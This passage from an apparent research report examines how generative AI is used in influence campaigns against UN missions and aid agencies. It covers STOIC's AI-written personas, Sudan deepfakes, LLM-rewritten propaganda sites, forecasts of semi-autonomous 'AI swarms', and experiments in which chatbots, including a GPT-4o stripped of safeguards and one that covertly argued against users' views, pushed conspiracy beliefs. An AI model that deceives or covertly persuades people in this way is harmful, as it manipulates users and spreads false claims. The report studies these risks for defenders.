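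The evidence of AI use comes from OpenAI, which supplied the models. According to its report *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), STOIC used them to write web articles and comments, and to invent personas of a chosen age, gender and location. Sometimes STOIC generated both a post and all the replies to it. Many of the profile pictures came from an older kind of image generator. STOIC used these pictures carelessly, giving several accounts the same face and sometimes having two of these accounts reply to the same post.

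The evidence that AI was used in the attacks on UNRWA is less direct. OpenAI lists UNRWA among the network's themes, but bases this on outside research from February 2024 rather than its own records. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, investigated the network separately. Its quarterly *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) also lists UNRWA as a target and says some of the comments were "likely" AI-generated, but doesn't identify which. Because the network automated so much of its writing, it probably automated some of its posts about UNRWA, but a person could have written the early ones.

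STOIC's main accusation was already in circulation. Benjakob (2024), in *Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA*, a report for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, wrote that the campaign was "not pushing out disinformation" but artificially amplifying existing claims and reports. According to L'Orient Today's *Israeli fake news site created to influence US lawmakers, Haaretz reports*, these concerned Israel's allegation that UNRWA employees had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. UN investigators later concluded that nine employees may have been involved. STOIC certainly ran an inauthentic network, but whether it also spread disinformation about UNRWA depends on whether individual posts repeated the allegation accurately or knowingly went further, for example by presenting the whole agency as part of Hamas.

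There is stronger evidence of who ran the campaign than of who paid for it. Meta and OpenAI traced the accounts to STOIC. The New York Times then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying the firm $2 million to influence Democratic members of the US Congress, according to OPB's *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (2024). The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied it. But four current and former members of his ministry had confirmed the government's role to the newspaper, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel ran fake social media accounts to secure US Congress military funding* (2024).

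Very little of the engagement was real. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts. About 500 accounts followed the pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. Some of these followers were probably fake too, because the network appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. When its accounts commented on the pages of politicians and news organisations, real users often called the comments propaganda.

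OpenAI found "little if any engagement" beyond the network's own accounts. The YouTube channel for the Canadian campaign had posted one video, which nobody had watched. Many replies had nothing to do with the posts they answered, such as a comment about Qatar "buying up" America under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. OpenAI placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads, meaning that it posted on several platforms but outsiders did not significantly amplify it.

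Both companies benefit from appearing to have caught the network early, and OpenAI warns that the engagement figures are incomplete because accounts had been removed earlier. Still, the two companies reached the same conclusion from different data. Several donors, including the United States, withdrew funding from UNRWA in 2024, but L'Orient Today attributes this to Israel's allegations themselves. There is no evidence that the fake accounts influenced their decisions.

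### Synthetic media in Sudan

In September and October 2025, as the RSF closed in on and captured El Fasher, the Thomson Foundation tracked manipulative posts about the war in Sudan. It found that both sides used generative AI. The RSF's images and videos were slick, while supporters of the army made cruder deepfakes and talking avatars. AI voice notes were especially hard for journalists to identify. Some AI images, including pictures of statues, glorified Abu Lolo, an RSF fighter who boasted of killing more than 2,000 people.

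The best-documented example is a picture of a terrified mother shielding her child from two gunmen. Khoubaib Ben Ziou, a digital producer at Al Jazeera who also makes AI art, created it for an Instagram reel and said clearly that it was AI-generated. Other people shared it as a photograph from El Fasher. Misbar, an Arabic fact-checking organisation, traced the picture to the reel, so the proof that AI was used is the artist's own statement. By November 2025 fact-checkers had found 800 shares in Arabic, English and French. One repost, by a media professional in Saudi Arabia who believed he was exposing RSF brutality, received 23,100 views.

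It is less clear who first passed off the picture as real. The Thomson Foundation says RSF-aligned operators fed it to well-known accounts, but does not name the operators. The most visible people who shared it were condemning the RSF. After fact-checkers exposed the picture, RSF supporters cited it to dismiss genuine footage of atrocities as fake.

A video with a false caption reached far more people. On 29 October an X account posted a clip that it said showed the RSF "terrorizing a mother and her children in Sudan". The post had almost 13 million views, but DW found that the footage showed something else. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one covers a single repost and the other a widely viewed original post. But both posts made the same accusation about the same subject in the same week, and the person who posted the video only had to write a caption.

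Neither item was about an aid organisation, nor were any of the examples in the Thomson Foundation's section on AI and deepfakes. The researchers found fraudulent humanitarian appeals in closed and semi-public groups, where AI-manipulated content also circulated, but they do not say that AI produced the appeals.

### What "890 million" measures

The Thomson Foundation classed 6,348 posts from those two months as information manipulation and reported in its summary that they "reached 890,225,854 users and generated 45,870 engagements". Darfur24, a Sudanese news site, repeated the reach figure as nearly 891 million users. That is about twenty times the population of Sudan, although 89 per cent of the posts were in Arabic. The posts include every kind of manipulation, from hate speech to recycled footage, so the figure does not measure the reach of AI-generated content in particular.

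The study also gives view counts for some individual posts. Comparing these with the likes, shares, comments and bookmarks that each post received shows that "reach" cannot mean views:

| Item in the Thomson Foundation study | Views | Engagements | Views per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok video predicting that Sudan would split in two | 507,800 | 17,596 | 29 |
| X post about a US Navy drone flight | 213,900 | 1,457 | 147 |
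| X post about a protest in London | 119,400 | 6,943 | 17 |
| X post alleging persecution of Christians | 87,900 | 1,478 | 59 |
| X repost of the AI picture of a mother and child | 23,100 | 628 | 37 |
| All 6,348 posts | 890,225,854 ("reach") | 45,870 | 19,408 |

The likely explanation is how Meltwater, the commercial media-monitoring service that the researchers used, measures reach. Meltwater's *PR Metrics* defines the reach of an online news article as the number of people who visit the website in a month, whether or not they open the article. If a site with a million monthly visitors publishes three misleading articles, each visitor is counted three times and the articles' combined reach is three million, even if hardly anyone reads them.

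When Meltwater estimates an article's advertising value, it assumes that only about 2.5 per cent of the site's audience will see the article. The Thomson Foundation reports a combined reach of 2.6 million for three articles on Erem News, a site based in the United Arab Emirates, which would mean about 65,000 views on that assumption. News sites and other digital media pages supplied 1,702 of the items in the study and could easily account for most of its total of 890 million, but this is an inference because the study does not define that total. Meltwater describes its reach figures as "estimates, not exact values".

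The engagement total is probably too low. The X post about the London protest and a YouTube video about Turkish aircraft had about 14,000 engagements between them, almost a third of the total for all 6,348 posts. Either the other posts averaged only five engagements each, or the total leaves many out. Meltwater acknowledges that it does not get all of X's data. The study's counts by platform also add up to 6,517, not 6,348.

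The true audience for a post therefore lies somewhere between its reach, which counts everyone who could have seen it, and its engagement, which counts only those who reacted to it. Neither figure shows how many people read a claim that a local kitchen is helping the enemy and told a neighbour without reacting to the post. An aid agency that wants to know whether an accusation is spreading would learn more from the views on each post and from asking people near its clinics what they have heard.

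### Ebola and the eastern DRC

During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, a TikTok account called "ur uganda" posted a video in which Jane Ruth Aceng, Uganda's former health minister, appeared to announce that all the country's schools would close because of the disease. Aceng had lost her post in the new cabinet of May 2026. JamiiCheck's *FALSE Dr. Ruth Aceng announces school lockdown* found no official statement or news report supporting the announcement. JamiiCheck also ran the video through Hive, a commercial detection tool, and concluded that it contained AI-generated speech and deepfake content.

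The change of minister and the lack of any official order are good evidence that the announcement was false. Only the result from Hive indicates that AI produced it, and a single detector can be wrong. It is therefore a probable deepfake. Its maker is unknown, and no effect has been established. It impersonated a politician and did not attack an aid organisation or a medical team, but a parent who believed it might have kept a child at home and doubted the next real instruction.

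Monitoring of the Congolese side of the outbreak has focused on what people say rather than how they produce it. Insecurity Insight's *Ebola Business* (2026) found no harmful information in the main posts it reviewed from 14–18 May. It sorted the harmful comments by message, so it would group an AI-written comment with a human-written one with the same message.

Even harmful comments are difficult to count. The briefing classed about 35 per cent of comments as harmful, including 15 per cent that expressed hate speech or wished death on ethnic groups. A later keyword search by Insecurity Insight, which misses implied claims, put the share for the same days at about 6 per cent. A count of AI-written comments would be much less reliable, because such comments contain no obvious keyword.

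False claims about MONUSCO reached large audiences before the latest outbreak. In November 2023 a video circulated that supposedly showed a UN drone that had crashed near Goma carrying gold, foreign currency and guns. PRNigeria's *Did a UN Drone loaded with Gold, Guns Crash In D.R Congo?* records more than 1.8 million views of the video on YouTube. It appeared under several captions, one of which accused MONUSCO of looting minerals and invited viewers to see who was destabilising the country.

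Synthetic media also circulated in the eastern DRC after M23's January 2025 offensive, as did false claims about MONUSCO. This does not show that AI produced any of those claims. Showing that would require finding a synthetic item that named or showed the peacekeepers.

In the Sahel, well-known examples of synthetic video promote military rulers. In January 2023, clips supporting the junta in Burkina Faso used talking avatars from Synthesia, a commercial video service. By 2025, AI-made songs praising the country's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, were spreading online, falsely credited to American stars. This material may strengthen governments that are hostile to the UN and to foreign aid organisations, but it contains no claims about a mission, so it is not an example of AI being used against one.

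### Claims of AI use without proof

One person interviewed for a Thomson Foundation study estimated that 90 per cent of the videos and posters that spread after the events in El Fasher, Sudan, were AI-generated. The study reports no sample or test to support this figure, so it would be wrong to quote it as a measurement. The interviewee may have been describing what reached their own phone during a network blackout, when hardly anyone could check anything.

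The study also describes videos by one TikTok account as artificially generated, without explaining how the researchers reached that conclusion. They may have had good reasons, but readers cannot assess them. RSF supporters used the same label to dismiss footage of an alleged chemical attack. An unsupported claim that something is AI-generated deserves the same caution whether it comes from a researcher or a party to the war.

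Sometimes "AI" refers to automation that spreads content rather than generating it. In August 2025 CDAC Network began a project with Valent, a company that looks for networks of inauthentic accounts in Sudan. CDAC Network says Valent's model monitors campaigns that "use AI to artificially increase their reach and impact". This could mean language models that write posts, or much simpler software that makes a human-written lie look popular by having hundreds of accounts share the same link.

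Some other material may or may not be AI-generated. In June 2026 Insecurity Insight noticed a small network of accounts spreading claims about attacks on Ebola teams in the DRC. A few accounts posted the allegations first, others reshared them, and others added commentary that changed their meaning. The posts included a widely shared video "of uncertain provenance". Such footage often circulates in private WhatsApp groups before it reaches X, which makes the original hard to find. The video could be genuine, old, mislabelled or AI-generated, so it should not be counted as an AI case unless someone establishes that it was generated.

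### Rare or poorly monitored?

Only one operation is therefore confirmed, and the link between its AI-written text and its posts about UNRWA is inferred. Many more cases involved older methods, including the Malian helicopter video, the "cash-in-trunks" clip and the forged letters attributed to mission leaders. These cases span a longer period than generative AI has been widely available, so the two totals cannot be compared as rates. The older cases do show that a campaign against a mission can attract attention without AI.

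Synthetic attacks on missions could also be uncommon. Many of the accusations are old. The researcher Christopher Nehring made this point to DW about the Ebola rumours. A campaigner can revive an old accusation with a voice note or an old clip, and real footage has the advantage of genuine details. In May 2024 Franklin and colleagues reported that Meta had not seen photorealistic AI media of politicians as a broader trend. AI models have improved greatly since then, so this is poor evidence about 2026.

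There is much stronger evidence that monitoring is weak. CDAC Network found that monitoring of false stories in Sudan depends largely on temporary projects with no shared protocols. According to Daily Sabah's *Social media fuels Sudan’s civil war, humanitarian crisis*, the fact-checkers at Beam Reports published about 40 investigations between May and July 2025, more than half of them about the war. A few months later, the Thomson Foundation collected more than 6,000 manipulative posts in two months. Fact-checkers must choose which posts to investigate, and they may never see a fake about an aid agency's local office.

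The Thomson Foundation's collection has large gaps. The foundation calls Facebook the primary platform for amplifying manipulation, but its main search produced only 15 Facebook posts because platforms often removed posts before the researchers could save them. The researchers have since added an archiving tool. They could not systematically search WhatsApp, which one Sudanese investigator called "the most dangerous place". For ethical reasons, they entered only groups they already had access to or had openly applied to join.

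The cases are also scattered, because fact-checkers such as Congo Check, PesaCheck and Africa Check publish their verdicts one at a time, in several languages and across many countries. To find a true total, researchers would have to search all their archives for synthetic images, voices and videos of peacekeepers, aid workers and medical teams, then check the evidence in each case. A count of one confirmed operation is therefore a minimum and does not show that such attacks are rare.

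The uncertainty is greatest for text. A synthetic video of a peacekeeper may contain visible errors, or its maker may admit to making it, but a generated comment that calls an aid worker a spy looks like any other comment. OpenAI could identify STOIC's writing because STOIC had used OpenAI's service. A group that runs a freely available model on its own computer leaves no records with an AI company, and its comments would appear in the monitoring data as ordinary public anger.

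## Does generative AI let campaigns produce more and reach more people?

Generative AI helps campaigns produce messages much more than it helps them reach people. The best measurement so far is of a Russian-linked website, which more than doubled its output after it began using a language model. There is no comparable evidence that a campaign gained an audience this way. STOIC, for example, automated much of its writing but reached almost nobody.

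### What AI makes cheaper at each stage

Large campaigns used to need large staffs. In 2016 a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, or only two or three per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Even if the count misses many short comments, much of the team's work was probably something other than writing, such as running the agency's 470 pages, accounts and groups.

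| Stage | What generative AI makes cheaper | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Articles, images and voices, in many versions | Knowing which accusation local people will find plausible |
| Translation | Versions in widely used languages | Dialect, idiom and languages with little training data |
| Personas | Names, life stories, pictures and a consistent style | Keeping accounts open and earning a reputation |
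| Posting | Rewording a message so that copies do not match | Getting anyone to see it |
| Reply | Answering many people at once | Getting real people to take the answers seriously |
| Adaptation | Sorting reactions and rewriting messages that fail | Learning what people offline think |

Older campaigns often posted the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines the newer possibility of having a model reword the message for each post. Platforms then can't find the network by searching for identical text, but they may still detect it if the accounts post at the same times.

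In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks for Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which small models running on ordinary computers cheaply wrote short political messages in the voices of invented people. They caution that these experiments do not show how much a complete campaign would cost.

Generative AI also saves less money where labour is cheap. In Bangui, the Russian network paid about €45 for an article and €3 for a protester. A language model could have written the article, but the network would still have needed the protesters, the radio station and the journalists who agreed to print its material.

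### A Russian-linked site before and after

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, in *Generative propaganda*. Its journalists were fictional, and it took most of its articles from other media. Until September 2023, the operators copied these almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the text stopped matching its sources and the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively, in line with the instructions.

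The researchers collected the 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the effect. Compared with the busier period before the fall, daily output rose 2.4 times. The model may not have caused the whole increase, because the operators could have changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

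Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, so faster writing alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The model let the operators use more sources, since it could translate Russian reports and add a partisan slant to mainstream ones. They also used it to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

To measure range, the researchers used software that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy:

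H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose whatever number of topics the researchers tried. This shows that the typical article mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more of them. A separate classifier detected more coverage of crime, guns and international news in October than in June, and less of US domestic news. The increases for crime and guns remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

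The site published more after the switch to AI, but its articles did not become noticeably less persuasive. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets moved readers towards the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. Since the earlier articles were copied from other outlets, this suggests the AI-written ones were roughly as persuasive as professional partisan writing. The experiment does not show how people in Goma would respond to a post about peacekeepers.

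The study also doesn't show that more articles brought more readers. DC Weekly's most successful story, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, was repeated by tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. It was one of more than a dozen carefully written false stories, and Wack and colleagues think the many rewritten news articles mainly served to make the site look genuine. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, similar ones appeared within months. Easily produced content may therefore be most useful for replacing exposed sites.

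### AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues use "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI agents that pursue an influence campaign together with some independence from human operators. They look for five properties:

- Multiplicity: there are several agents or personas.
- Coordination: the agents serve a shared objective.
- Persistence: they keep identities, memories or roles over time.
- Adaptation: they change their behaviour when users, platforms or events change.
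- Collective agency: they divide up tasks and revise tactics with little human direction.

A thousand fake accounts that repost a script on a timetable are therefore not a swarm, even if AI wrote all of it. The paper sorts AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. At the lowest level, people use AI to write or translate. At the second, people direct a set of synthetic personas. At the third, agents respond to engagement and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. DC Weekly fits the lowest level and STOIC roughly the second.

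Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms are running influence operations at scale, though the components are available and improving quickly. They expect teams of people and models to come first, with models supplying volume, translation and variety while people supply judgement, accounts and local knowledge. In Ethiopia, the government already organises what researchers call a "media army" of officials, paid activists and supporters abroad. Former officials and pro-government accounts have also shared AI-made images, video and music promoting the country's claim to access to the Red Sea. An organisation like this could add AI agents to the people it already has, but this is a forecast, and none of the Ethiopian material the researchers describe attacks a mission.

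### How well models write and speak local languages

A campaign against a mission may need Swahili in the eastern DRC, Lingala in Kinshasa, Hausa in Niger, Bambara in Mali or Sango in the Central African Republic. Three studies from 2026 roughly indicate what models can do.

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial translation systems on sentences about pandemics. It compared their output with human translations using two automatic scores, and called a system usable only if it passed both. *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) asked three native speakers of each of ten languages to rate recordings from 1 to 5 without knowing which were synthetic. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorted languages by whether they have enough data, tests and model support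 for AI safety research.

| Language | Readiness for safety research | Translation from English, best score (pass mark 45) | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Fully ready | 62 | Best system rated 4.88; human recordings 4.14 |
| Hausa | Fully ready | 53, but failed the second score | Best system rated 4.13; human recordings 4.50 |
| Lingala | Emerging | 66 | No listener ratings; software misheard about 3% of words from the best system |
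| Bambara | Emerging | Not tested | On sale, but not tested |
| Sango | Emerging | Not tested | Not tested |

AI-generated Swahili is clearly good enough for propaganda. But the people recorded for comparison were reading prepared text, so the ratings do not show that a synthetic voice would pass for a neighbour's voice note. The translation test also left out Congolese Swahili because the researchers could not download the data, and a model that writes good standard Swahili may still produce text that sounds foreign in Bunia.

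The Lingala score comes from Microsoft's translator, and the next-best system scored only 46. Microsoft's system also scored higher translating into Lingala than out of it, the reverse of the usual pattern. It may have been trained on the test sentences, which have been public since 2020.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), human judges gave model translations 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for Hausa, but only 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe, another West African language. Bambara is harder to assess. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, often failed to answer in Bambara, but *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) lists a company in Senegal that offers synthetic speech in Bambara, Lingala and Hausa.

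Results averaged across systems can understate what a campaign could do, because a campaign needs only one system that works. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passed text through chains of languages and measured how much of its quality remained. For African and South American languages with little data, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7. Models released since these tests are probably better.

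A small specialised model can also outperform a large general one. When listeners rated speech in Oromo, an Ethiopian language, Google's commercial system scored 2.50 and a small model that Guzmán and colleagues had trained on Oromo recordings scored 4.18. The small model also scored higher than the human recordings did.

AI's poor writing in some languages gives speakers of those languages limited protection. Errors may expose a fake persona, but Schroeder and colleagues describe a "double asymmetry" in which the shortage of data that makes AI write badly in a language also makes automated moderation and fact-checking in it less reliable. Attackers can switch to French or Arabic, or pay someone to correct the text, but moderation systems have to handle whatever language people use.

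Machines generally translate into English better than out of it. This helps missions, because staff can often get the gist of hostile posts even in languages that no model writes well. Replying in those languages is harder. Bansal and colleagues found that translation into English was usable for about half of the African languages they tested, but translation in both directions was usable only for Swahili, Lingala and Arabic. Even for Dinka, a major language of South Sudan, neither direction was usable. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of the pandemic sentences, a problem that could slow down health teams as well as propagandists.

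### How claims travel where few people are online

Schroeder and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Use is much lower in some countries with large missions, such as the Central African Republic, where barely a tenth of people have access. The regional average includes South Sudan but not Sudan, which the union counts among the Arab states.

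Most people therefore hear an online claim from somebody else. Sociologists call this a two-step flow, in which a few people take in the news and pass it on to those around them. The few who are online include journalists, teachers, officials and religious leaders, so a campaign that reaches only them can still have its claims repeated on a radio phone-in or to a congregation. Radio was the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024–2025.

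Suppose a fake account posts that an aid agency's food is poisoned. A trader in the city hears the claim in a WhatsApp voice note and tells customers at the market, and one of them tells her village. That customer never sees that the account is two weeks old and has no friends, and a correction under the original post will probably not reach her.

Disinformation can also reach people through relatives abroad. Malians living abroad wrote a substantial share of the posts in one study of Malian Twitter that Schroeder and colleagues cite. They usually have better internet connections than their families at home, but may know less about recent local events.

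People can share files without an internet connection. In early 2025 BBC Media Action, the broadcaster's charity, interviewed eight young men in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. They described rumours spreading on Facebook and WhatsApp, by word of mouth, and from phone to phone over Bluetooth or the file-sharing app SHAREit, according to the IFRC. A video shared directly between phones has no public view count, and a platform that deletes the original cannot delete the copies.

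Shutting down the internet does not stop a rumour that people have already saved or heard, and it cuts them off from anyone who could check it. The IFRC says internet restrictions in the Rohingya camps in 2019–2020 worsened the problem of false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. Governments also use shutdowns for their own ends. During Uganda's 2021 election, the authorities blocked Facebook after it suspended a network of fake accounts linked to the government. There is little evidence on whether shutdowns reduce violence against missions, and they cut off staff who need to warn one another.

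### Is supply the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before language models existed, and an extra story has no effect unless someone wants it and sees it. On this view, demand and distribution limit the effect of misinformation, and AI mainly increases supply.

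Better or more personal content may also change little. Polished material can look less authentic, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. Language models do little to improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person, and most people who receive a targeted message pay it little attention. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

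Much of the evidence about missions supports them, including STOIC's tiny audience and the Malian helicopter video, which spread without AI. But demand may be easier to meet in a war zone than in a country with many trusted news outlets, where a false claim faces more competition.

Some producers also publish more when production gets cheaper. A community member in China told the IFRC that people feed old disaster photographs into GPT to make fake images, because "online views equal money". If each post earns very little, lower production costs make more posts worth publishing, even if most fail.

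Cheap synthetic audio in local languages changes less than it might seem to. A militia supporter in Ituri can record a voice note for free, in the right accent, and send it to groups where people know the speaker. Synthetic speech is more useful to an outsider who has no local speakers, or to someone who wants one message in twenty voices. The outsider still has to get the recording into closed groups or onto the radio, and usually needs local people to do that. Audio therefore mostly fits the argument of Simon and his colleagues.

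Automated replies affect distribution, because an account with no followers can reach a news outlet's audience by commenting under its posts. In the DRC, most of the comments about aid that Insecurity Insight sampled in 2025 appeared under news outlets' posts. STOIC tried automated replies in 2024, but they were clumsy and often irrelevant. Current models would make those mistakes much less often, but no field study has measured whether better replies bring a campaign more readers.

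Fake replies could also do damage without reaching many residents. Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists and officials who treat social media as a measure of public opinion may mistake fabricated agreement for real agreement. Aid agencies face the same risk, especially when they have few comments to assess. After the Kakumba killings, only four of the 16 public comments doubted that the victims were genuine volunteers. Ten convincing fake accounts expressing the same doubt could have made it the majority view in the comments.

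## Does generative AI make false claims more believable and true evidence less so?

Language models can write false claims that persuade readers about as well as human propaganda does, and many people cannot tell synthetic voices and videos from real ones. The effect on true evidence is harder to measure. Anyone accused of wrongdoing can now call a real recording fake. In experiments, claiming that evidence was fake helped American politicians against written reports but rarely against video.

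### Persuasion by articles and chatbots

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, that tested whether a language model could write propaganda as persuasive as real examples. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 per cent agreed, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version.

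A little human help made the AI articles more persuasive. When the researchers discarded two of the 18 articles for missing the point, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, no longer significantly below the original. With better prompts and only the best article on each topic, it reached 52.7 per cent. That last figure is inflated because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, and a propagandist would not have those results in advance. The experiment also used GPT-3, which is long obsolete, so its results are now a historical baseline.

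More recent experiments test conversations, in which a model can respond to a person's particular doubts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

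The truth therefore had no clear advantage on average, although arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes of mind. About a quarter of the checkable claims that the unrestricted model made in support of the theories were false. When the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to about 4.6 points. A later model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time, but a propagandist can choose a model that complies. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods brought belief below its starting point. Hearing the case for a theory also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. This matters because rumours spread only if people repeat them.

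In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all four chatbots changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The comparison favours the chatbots, because participants could talk with them but only watch the video, which lasted a minute at most. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if the researchers had first suggested that it was biased against their side. Accusing an aid agency of bias could weaken its messages in the same way, even if they are true.

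All these experiments guaranteed that participants would receive the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruiting 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect could be due to chance.

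The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Forty per cent of its users never saw it mention the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But this cannot fully explain the chatbot's small effect, which would be only about 0.06 standard deviations even if it occurred entirely among the other 60 per cent.

False claims about missions usually reach people through a post, a voice note or a neighbour's remark, not a long conversation with a machine. The large effects therefore better indicate how an AI agent could influence someone who keeps replying to it than how thousands of generated posts would influence their readers. All the participants in the experiments by Goldstein, Costello and Velez were Americans. People in Ituri or Darfur may have more reason to doubt a stranger's text but fewer ways to check it, so the effects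 there could be larger or smaller.

### Recognising synthetic video and voices

Three studies tested whether people could distinguish generated video from real footage. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), about 118 student volunteers, most from technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 reviewers judged scenes of wars, disasters and other emergencies. A model generated each synthetic clip by continuing from a frame of real footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged historical footage, film scenes and nature clips.

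| Study | Synthetic clips recognised | Real clips mistaken for synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | 43–79%, depending on how AI made them | 36% |

Newer methods are harder to recognise. The students identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the fakes in two collections made largely with older techniques, such as face-swapping. They did worst with clips that a freely available model, LTX 2.3, had made by animating a still from a real video. They could not tell these from genuine clips, calling 25.2 per cent of them fake compared with 24.0 per cent of the genuine ones. Among the crisis scenes, 633 synthetic clips fooled all five reviewers who judged them.

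Mistaking real clips for fakes also matters. Suppose one in ten clips a person sees is synthetic, and the person judges them as the students did. Out of 1,000 clips, they would correctly reject about 53 of the 100 fakes but wrongly reject 216 of the 900 real ones, so about four-fifths of the clips they rejected would be real. People probably call fewer clips fake in daily life than in a test about fakes, but general suspicion is still a poor defence when most footage is genuine.

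Cloned voices are convincing too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was an AI clone of that speaker, the median participant answered "same person" for 83.3 per cent of the pairs. The figure was 100 per cent for two real recordings of one speaker and 11.1 per cent for two different people with similar voices, so participants could usually tell different speakers apart.

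### A local leader's voice and an old clip

A faked voice note from a local leader may be more convincing than a polished fake video. Suppose a vaccination team is due in a village, and a voice note circulates in which the district chief seems to tell parents to keep their children indoors. A video of vaccinators misbehaving would show strangers, whereas the voice note carries an instruction from someone people already obey. People can understand it without being able to read, have no picture to examine, and expect a forwarded recording to sound rough. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, calls impersonation "a critical risk in the humanitarian space" because of the credibility of local leaders and community organisations.

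Voice clones are probably less likely to fool listeners who know the voice well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people recognise the voices of friends and partners reliably but make more mistakes with voices they know only slightly. The chief's family might notice a clone that fools people who have heard him twice on the radio. A governor or bishop, whom many people have heard but few know well, may therefore be a better target for cloning than a village elder. This is an inference, since the paper's experiments used only unfamiliar voices.

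Cloned voices have appeared in Sudan's war. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted a recording in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers at Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) analysed 106 of the most-liked comments on the post. About 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent trust. But only about 10 per cent of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI, while 37 per cent concerned Gould's reputation or motives. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what al-Burhan had supposedly said.

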